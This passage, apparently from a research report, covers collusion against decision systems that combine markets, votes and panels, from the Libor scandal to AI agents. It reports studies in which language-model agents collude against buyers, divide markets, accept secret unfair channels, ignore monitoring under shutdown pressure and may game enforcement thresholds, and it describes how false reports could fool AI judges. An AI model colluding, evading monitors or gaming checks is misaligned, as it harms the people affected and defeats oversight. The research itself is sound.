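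A combining rule that counted institutions or viewers would have given Channel N hardly any weight. Channel N succeeded because the video was evidence that people could judge for themselves. One honest channel may be enough if it can publish proof, even when every other channel is corrupt. If it can publish only a different opinion, the public has to decide whom to believe, and Wang and colleagues proved that no rule can always solve that problem. Channel N was honest, but it would not have brought down the government if nobody had leaked the video.

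### Libor

Montesinos had to persuade outsiders to betray their institutions, but the London Interbank Offered Rate (Libor) relied on a panel of banks that already had a stake in the result. Each morning these banks reported the interest rate at which they could borrow from other banks, and the published rate determined payments on loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. The banks also traded these derivatives, so one of their traders might gain from a higher rate on one day and a lower rate on another.

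In the late 2000s, the dollar and yen Libor panels usually had 16 banks each. The calculation discarded the four highest and four lowest reports and averaged the remaining eight. If one bank raised its report by a basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) and stayed among the middle eight, the published rate rose by an eighth of a basis point. On contracts covering $100 billion for three months, that increase is worth about $312,500.

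A false report could affect the result even if the calculation discarded it, because it could push an honest high report into the average and an honest low one out. Suppose the 16 reports run from 1 to 16 basis points above some base rate, one basis point apart. The middle eight run from 5 to 12 and average 8.5. If the lowest bank reports 20 instead of 1, the calculation discards the 20 along with 14, 15 and 16, but the middle eight now run from 6 to 13 and average 9.5.

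| Low banks that switch to a report of 20 | Published rate above the base |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5 |
| One | 9.5 |
| Two | 10.5 |
| Four | 12.5 |
| Five | 13.9 |

Up to four banks can only shift the average within the range of honest reports. If a fifth joins them, one false report enters the average, so a more extreme lie would move it further. In calm markets, honest reports were often much closer together than in this example, and a few banks acting together would have moved the rate by only a fraction of a basis point. Such shifts were hard to notice but still profitable for a trader with a large enough position.

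This is why traders sent requests to other banks as well as their own. In December 2012 the UK's Financial Services Authority found more than 2,000 documented requests for improper reports at UBS, involving at least 45 people. UBS paid about $1.5 billion in penalties to US, British and Swiss authorities. Tom Hayes, who traded yen derivatives at UBS and later at Citigroup, asked colleagues, brokers and traders at rival banks to help move the yen rate.

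The brokers were especially useful because they dealt with many banks at once. At the brokerage ICAP, one broker sent a daily email with suggested Libor rates, which some banks copied in their own reports. Changing the email could therefore shift several apparently independent reports, as a false poll might shift several forecasts. In one arrangement, UBS paid brokers £15,000 a quarter for at least 18 months for their help, a very small sum compared with the positions at stake.

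Nobody knows exactly how far these requests moved the rate. A message asking for a higher report proves an attempt, but the bank might have reported the same figure anyway, and traders at different banks sometimes wanted the rate to move in opposite directions. Regulators found that some attempts succeeded but could not measure the effect of each one. The arithmetic above suggests that one bank's effect would usually have been small, and that coordination mattered mainly because it combined several small effects.

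A larger distortion arose without a coalition. During the financial crisis, a bank that admitted it was paying high rates to borrow risked looking weak. Barclays lowered its reports after attracting unwelcome attention for submitting higher ones than its competitors. If most banks report too low a figure for the same reason, the honest reports become outliers, and a trimmed average discards them. Guo and Kong's protection against dishonest experts requires an honest group large enough to define the middle, and the banks' shared motive may have left too few honest ones.

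Prosecutors had mixed success in the Libor cases. In the United States, an appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Rabobank traders, Anthony Allen and Anthony Conti, in 2017 because prosecutors had used testimony that British authorities had compelled. In 2022 the same court reversed the convictions of Matthew Connolly and Gavin Black, formerly of Deutsche Bank, holding that prosecutors had not proved the bank's reports false. Each report estimated the rate at which the bank could borrow, and several estimates might have been true on the same morning, so choosing the one that suited the bank's traders did not make the report false.

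In Britain, a jury convicted Hayes in 2015, and another convicted Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader, in 2019 over Euribor, a similar benchmark for the euro. The UK Supreme Court quashed both convictions in July 2025. The trial judges had told the juries, in effect, that a report influenced by a bank's trading interests could not be honest. The Supreme Court ruled that honesty was a question for the jury. It said a properly instructed jury could have convicted Hayes on the evidence, and it did not find either man innocent. Courts had already acquitted six brokers accused of helping Hayes.

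An organisation's experts might honestly put a project's chance of success anywhere from 40% to 55%. If a coalition pays each of them to choose the top of that range, the panel accepts a project it would have rejected, yet nobody could prove any expert's figure false. This is still manipulation, but a court may be unable to punish it.

Fines and the traders' chat messages did more to end the manipulation than the combining rule did. Regulators eventually phased Libor out, and the last panel of banks for the dollar rate stopped reporting in June 2023. The main replacements rely on the prices of actual transactions. Moving those prices usually requires trading at a loss, whereas a bank could change its Libor report for free.

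### What known cases leave out

These cases came to light partly because they left unusually good records. UMA's votes and Eisenberg's transfers are on public blockchains, Montesinos kept videos, and Libor traders put their requests in writing. A coalition that paid in cash and kept no notes would be much harder to find. The share of joint attacks that outsiders discover can't be estimated from these cases. Four known cases would suggest about 40 attacks if that share is one in ten, and about 400 if it is one in a hundred.

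The known cases may also involve larger or clumsier coalitions than is usual for such attacks. More people knew about the bribes in Peru and the requests at UBS than a careful conspirator would want, and any of them could have talked. These cases therefore don't show that corrupting several channels normally takes dozens of people, or that someone normally exposes it.

The opposite bias affects any estimate of how well combining works. If a coalition estimates the cost of manipulating a market, a vote and a panel and decides it is too high, there is no scandal to investigate. Combining them has protected the organisation, but nobody outside the coalition knows. Counting only attacks that happened therefore leaves out deterrence, which is much of the case for combining.

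A fair estimate would need to start with a list of decisions chosen before anyone knew which had been attacked, including decisions protected by a single channel. Barron's random sample of UMA votes comes closest, but the investigators could see who had a bet, not who would have voted differently without one.

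## AI systems as participants in several channels

Montesinos had to bribe judges, legislators and broadcasters separately, and any of them could have refused or talked. AI systems can remove this obstacle. Different people can use copies of one language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to trade in a market, decide how to vote and write expert opinions. If the organisation's traders, members and panellists all rely on the same model, hundreds of participants across the three channels may be drawing on a single source of judgement.

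AI participants can fail together because they make the same mistakes, because they pursue similar goals, or because they agree to help one another. An agreement usually leaves messages that somebody could find, but shared mistakes and similar goals require no contact. A coalition can also exploit a shared mistake, because a misleading report that persuades one copy of a model will probably persuade the others.

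### How often models make the same mistakes

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how often models err together when they approve or reject something. They tested 20 downloadable models from ten families and eight that companies offer online, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models judged 1,557 items with known answers: factual claims, solutions to maths problems, short computer programs, and answers to questions that people often get wrong. About half of the items were bad, such as maths solutions with a planted arithmetic error. Every model judged every item four times, producing 174,384 votes.

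Li and Hai treat a model's judgement of an item as a hidden score,

√ρ·W + √(1 − ρ)·ε

where W is the same for every model, ε varies from model to model, and ρ is the correlation between two models' scores. A model approves an item if its score falls below a cutoff. When the same model judged an item several times, with some randomness in its answers, the median estimate of ρ was 1.00, and a majority of three such answers was hardly better than one. For downloadable models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones.

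These correlations are between the hidden scores, so they are higher than the correlations between the errors themselves. If two models are each wrong on 20% of items and ρ is 0.6, they are both wrong on about 10% of items, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is then about 0.37.

Adding more models has limited value. In Li and Hai's theory, a majority of an unlimited number of equally accurate models errs with probability

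Φ(Φ⁻¹(q)/√ρ)

where q is one model's error rate and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With q = 20% and ρ = 0.6, the majority is still wrong 14% of the time. Real committees also gained little from size. Going from three models to 25 reduced losses from wrong decisions by 11% to 21% in three of the four tasks, and increased them by 3% in maths.

Choosing models from different developers may not prevent shared errors. In Li and Hai's sample, models from the same family were no more alike in their errors on bad items than models from different families, after adjusting for ability and task. Asking the downloadable models to reason step by step reduced the correlation on bad items in fact-checking and truthfulness, but made no clear difference for the eight commercial models.

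Other researchers have found similar overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among three wrong options would match a third of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers. The 2026 audit *Nine judges, two effective votes* found that nine leading models used as judges supplied about as much information as two independent judges would. By the earlier formula for the variance of an average, nine estimates are worth two independent ones when their errors have a correlation of about 0.44.

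Correlated models can still be useful if the organisation chooses carefully how many of them must approve an item. Li and Hai estimated the models' error rates and correlations from half of the items and used them to choose voting rules for the other half. Rules that accounted for whether accepting a bad item was worse than rejecting a good one reduced losses by 13% compared with a simple majority, even when Li and Hai assumed that errors were independent. Including the measured correlations brought the reduction to 16%.

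### When every model agrees

Unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than approval by all but one. Suppose half of all projects are good, and each of nine models approves a good project 90% of the time, independently. On 10% of bad projects, a shared flaw leads all nine to approve. On the other bad projects, each approves 10% of the time, independently. All nine models approve 39% of good projects and 10% of bad ones, so a unanimous approval is right about 79% of the time. Exactly eight approve another 39% of good projects but almost no bad ones, so an eight-to-one approval is nearly always right.

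Li and Hai prove that unanimous approvals can be less reliable in their theoretical model when errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. Their votes do not show that this happened in practice. The average correlations on good and bad items were almost equal, although some pairs of AI models differed more. However, a coalition that wants bad proposals accepted could create the necessary difference, because it has a reason to deceive the AI models only when a proposal is bad.

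*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* estimates how often a whole panel would be wrong. All of its own figures come from formulas or simulations, not from real panels. Its main example has 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time:

| Advisers' errors | Source of figures | All 14 wrong | At least two on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Formula | 1 in 20 million questions | 95% of questions |
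| Correlated, ρ = 0.2 | Simulation | 1 in 2,000 | 82.5% |
| Correlated, ρ = 0.5 | Simulation | 1 in 66 | 63% |

The correlations here are again between hidden scores. Even the higher one is below the average that Li and Hai measured between model families, so the simulated rates are not extreme. The paper proposes treating unusually low disagreement as a warning that advisers are not independent. But a panel will also agree when the questions are easy, and some patterns of correlated errors produce more disagreement than independence would. An organisation would need to know how hard its questions were to use this warning.

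### Similar goals without communication

Programs that learn by trial and error can arrive at collusive prices without exchanging messages. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites a simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which competing pricing programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, although nobody had programmed them to collude.

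Language models can do something similar by dividing a market. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated two firms that chose each round how much of two goods to produce. The price of each good fell as the firms produced more of it. Each firm was run by a language model that was told to maximise profit. The model could see past prices, quantities and profits but could not message its competitor. If each firm largely leaves one good to the other, both can avoid competition and charge more.

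The researchers compared each firm's output with what it would have produced as a best response to its competitor. They classified collusion as severe when the firms specialised far more than this, or when one firm dominated a good. For example, if the competitive benchmark were an even split, a firm with about 95% of sales of one good would meet the threshold. Half of the 90 runs without rules against collusion were severe by this definition. Pairs of different models divided the market about as much as pairs of the same model.

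Idle capacity or poor experimentation by the models might also produce lopsided output, so a division of the market doesn't prove there was a plan. The comparison with the competitive benchmark makes an innocent explanation less likely, but the effect on buyers can be the same either way.

The organisation could face a similar problem. Suppose several investors own shares in the company that would build the project, and each tells an AI agent to increase the value of the investor's holdings. One agent might buy contracts to raise the project's market price, another might vote for the project, and a third might advise a panellist to support it. The agents could manipulate all three channels, yet an investigator would find no agreement or contact between them.

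### Deliberate collusion in auctions

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI sellers would cooperate against buyers. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded metal in lots over 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. In most conditions, the sellers could message one another each round, but their instructions did not suggest using the messages to collude.

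In the first comparison, all sellers used GPT-4.1, and the researchers ran ten sessions with messages and ten without. Another language model scored the sellers' written reasoning for signs of coordination, without seeing their messages. Sellers who could communicate had higher coordination scores, and their asking prices rose above $90 and became more alike. Other sessions added a warning that a monitor was reading the messages, a threat from the chief executive to shut down sellers with poor profit margins, or both. The table gives averages with 95% intervals:

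| Condition | Trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) | $613 (385–919) |
| Messages | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $451 (381–521) |
| Messages and monitoring | $86.24 (85.15–87.30) | $365 (258–481) |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) | $378 (200–593) |
| Messages, monitoring and pressure | $96.16 (95.65–96.55) | $450 (326–579) |

The effect of communication on actual trades is uncertain, because the price intervals with and without messages overlap. Sellers who could communicate also earned less on average, probably because they lost sales by holding out for higher prices. The messages therefore had a clearer effect on what the sellers tried to do than on what they achieved.

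Pressure had a much clearer effect, raising the average price by almost $6. The warning reduced prices when sellers were not under pressure, but once they were, monitoring made no visible difference. An organisation that relies on warnings should therefore test them on agents that have strong reasons to ignore them.

The choice of model also mattered. In a separate set of sessions, groups of Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers compromised with buyers more readily than groups of GPT-4.1 sellers. Trade prices averaged $88.63 for the Claude groups, $91.44 for the GPT-4.1 groups and $89.37 for mixed groups. The intervals around these averages also overlap, and newer models have since replaced both.

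### Secret advantages

The auction sellers already had a way to communicate. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether AI agents would accept a secret advantage they knew to be unfair. The agents played a bluffing card game and a game in which players harvest a shared resource that they must also maintain. Zeng and Rudzicz offered a player either a private channel to a partner or strategic hints that only the two would see. The offer described the advantage as secret and unfair to the other players. The player could decline without penalty, and the partner also had to consent.

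Ten of the 12 models accepted both offers at least 98% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. When the researchers removed the language about unfairness but kept the advantage private, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the private channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the private channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the offer when it mentioned unfairness and accepted it when it did not.

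To check whether models simply take any tool they are offered, Zeng and Rudzicz also offered fair tools that every player could use. The ten models that had accepted the unfair offers took the fair tools 95% to 100% of the time. Their behaviour therefore shows that a clear statement of unfairness was not enough to stop them, but not that they preferred unfair advantages. Qwen2.5-72B accepted every fair tool and refused every unfair one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused both kinds. Under the neutral wording, these two models accepted ordinary tools at most 37% of the time, less often than the secret ones, so a general willingness to accept tools doesn't explain their change of behaviour.

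Acceptance also depended on the instructions. When the researchers removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret hints fell from 100% to 14%, but it still always accepted the private channel. An explicit ethical warning reduced acceptance to 16% or less among the larger and commercial models. A coalition trying to recruit AI agents would have no reason to include such a warning.

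One model's refusal could prevent another from colluding because both partners had to consent. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of secret hints, but it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance. A coalition made up only of copies of a willing model would not face this obstacle.

Zeng and Rudzicz then let four small models, which anyone can download, play with the tools. Once two players in the card game had a private channel, they challenged other players' claims 31% of the time, down from 98%, and their average score per game rose from about 10 to 32. About three-quarters of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. Games without the tools showed no similar change. The results from the private channel are better evidence of collusion than those from the hints, because the hints told players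 to protect their partners, whereas players with the channel worked out their own plans.

None of these tests combines different kinds of channel. Agrawal and colleagues and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied markets, Li and Hai studied committee votes, and Zeng and Rudzicz ran their two games separately. The tests show that some models make correlated errors and that some will cooperate at others' expense, but not whether AI agents that cooperate in a market would also coordinate a vote or a panel's opinion on the same decision.

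### Published rules and penalties

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tested two ways to stop their simulated firms from dividing the market. They first added a written ban on collusion to each model's instructions. Separately, they published a set of rules and had a program check output for suspicious patterns after each round. The program could issue warnings, fines and suspensions. Fines started at 35% of a firm's profit for the round and rose to 75% and then 100% for repeated violations. A firm could return to good standing by changing its behaviour.

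| Condition (90 runs each) | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion | Average level, from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% | 3.10 |
| Written ban only | 44.4% | 68.9% | 3.02 |
| Published rules with penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% | 1.82 |

The written ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it. Penalties reduced average collusion in all six combinations of models through constant enforcement. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

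The results call for caution, partly because the enforcement program monitored market concentration and specialisation, the same two features the researchers used to measure collusion. The firms may therefore have learned to stay below the program's thresholds without competing as hard as the scores suggest. Their profits fell by about 16%, but an unknown part of that drop came from fines. The researchers also warn that fixed thresholds encourage firms to find ways around them, and that the results may not hold for more firms or for firms that can communicate.

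Such rules would also be harder to enforce across the organisation's channels. Economic theory predicts how much a competing firm would produce, so a program can compare actual output with that prediction. Nobody has a similar benchmark for a correct vote, so a penalty for agreement would also punish agents that agree because they are right.

### What measures against human cartels offer

Idowu and colleagues surveyed the methods people use to deter collusion and asked which might work for AI agents. They grouped the methods into sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance. The European Commission used both sanctions and leniency in 2016, when it fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion for coordinating prices. One of them, MAN, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

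Sanctions for AI agents could include lower scores during training, loss of access to tools or messages, and exclusion from a market. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs received a penalty for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell close to zero as the penalty grew. But it can be hard to trace a collusive outcome to a particular agent, or to show that an agent intended it. A developer whose model is banned could also release a slightly altered copy under another name.

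Leniency works against cartels because each member fears that another will confess first. Idowu and colleagues propose a similar reward for the first AI agent to report a collusive plan. This seems more promising for agents based on different models than for copies of one model. If every copy reasons the same way, each may conclude that the others will stay silent if it does, and so have no reason to fear betrayal.

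Market design may help even if the organisation can't identify the colluders. Auctioneers often use sealed bids because a cartel in an open auction can see who has broken its agreement and punish them at once. The organisation could likewise keep votes and panel opinions secret until everyone has submitted them. Agents then couldn't respond to one another's votes, though they could still make the same mistakes or follow a plan agreed earlier.

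Too much enforcement may stop agents from cooperating in useful ways. Idowu and colleagues list the boundary between helpful cooperation and harmful collusion as an open problem. In the organisation, two AI panellists who share evidence may reach a better verdict, as human panellists can, but if that evidence is false, they will fail together.

### Language models as judges of disputed bets

Some developers hope to use AI to settle prediction markets, which could reduce the power of UMA voters with conflicts of interest. The best models that Wen and colleagues tested usually agreed with UMA's results in disputed markets. They were also consistent. Qwen Max, for example, gave the same answer in all three attempts for 96% of the markets. But Li and Hai found that repeated answers from one model add little independent evidence.

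Agreement with UMA also doesn't show whether a model would catch a manipulated vote, because if a coalition had forced a false result, a model that rejected it would be marked wrong. The models could search for anything published before UMA's decision, so they may have read arguments from people who wanted a particular result.

Models were much worse at predicting disputes. Wen and colleagues gave four of them the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had led to a dispute, and asked which ones had. The models were right between 40% and 57% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed at random. An organisation could not rely on these models to decide in advance which markets need a human judge.

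*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) used outcomes determined by Kalshi instead of UMA. Three models (GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B) settled 1,189 questions that Kota had not selected for being disputed. All three received the same evidence, up to ten sources per question.

The best single model was right 82.4% of the time. Combining the three models' answers in a vote that gave more weight to confident answers raised this to 83.4%, or 12 more correct answers. If all three models had been as accurate as the best one and their errors had been independent, a simple majority vote would have been right about 92% of the time. Instead, the correlations between their errors were 0.53 to 0.69. Some of this correlation may come from the shared evidence, since one misleading source could mislead all three.

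When the models debated, each reading the others' answers and able to revise its own, accuracy fell to about 76%, below that of any model working alone. Kota attributes this to confidently wrong models persuading others that had been right. Dietrich and Spiekermann expect discussion to help human groups on balance because it spreads evidence, but these models already had the same evidence and could share only arguments.

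The three models were still right 97.9% of the time on the 47% of questions where they all gave the same answer with high confidence. Kota proposes to settle such questions automatically and send the rest to people, which would save a lot of human work on ordinary questions. But a coalition could then settle a market without human review by spreading false reports that convinced all three models. The 97.9% figure comes from ordinary questions, so it doesn't measure how often such an attack would succeed.

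An AI judge would be somewhat independent of UMA's voters, since it holds no tokens and has no bet on the outcome. But it would not be an independent check on the market if traders used the same model to decide what to buy, because the model's mistakes would move the price and its ruling would then confirm that price. Someone must also choose the model, write its instructions and select its sources, and a coalition could bribe that person instead of the voters. An AI judge would add more protection if it used different evidence from the traders and people reviewed a random sample of its unanimous decisions.

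### AI safety techniques that fail together

Developers face a similar problem when they combine techniques to keep AI systems from causing harm. Because no single technique is reliable enough, many researchers favour defence in depth, in which several techniques protect against one another's failures. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue that this works only to the extent that the techniques fail under different conditions. If they all had the same failure modes, using several would be no safer than using one. Dung and Mai examine how far seven techniques share seven failure modes, and discuss the implications for current risks and research priorities.

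Their argument gives a reason to value a technique for what it adds to the others, as well as for how well it works alone. Suppose one safeguard fails in 10% of cases. If a second fails in only 5% of cases, but all of them are among that 10%, both fail in 5% of cases. If the second instead fails in 20% of cases, independently of the first, both fail in only 2%.
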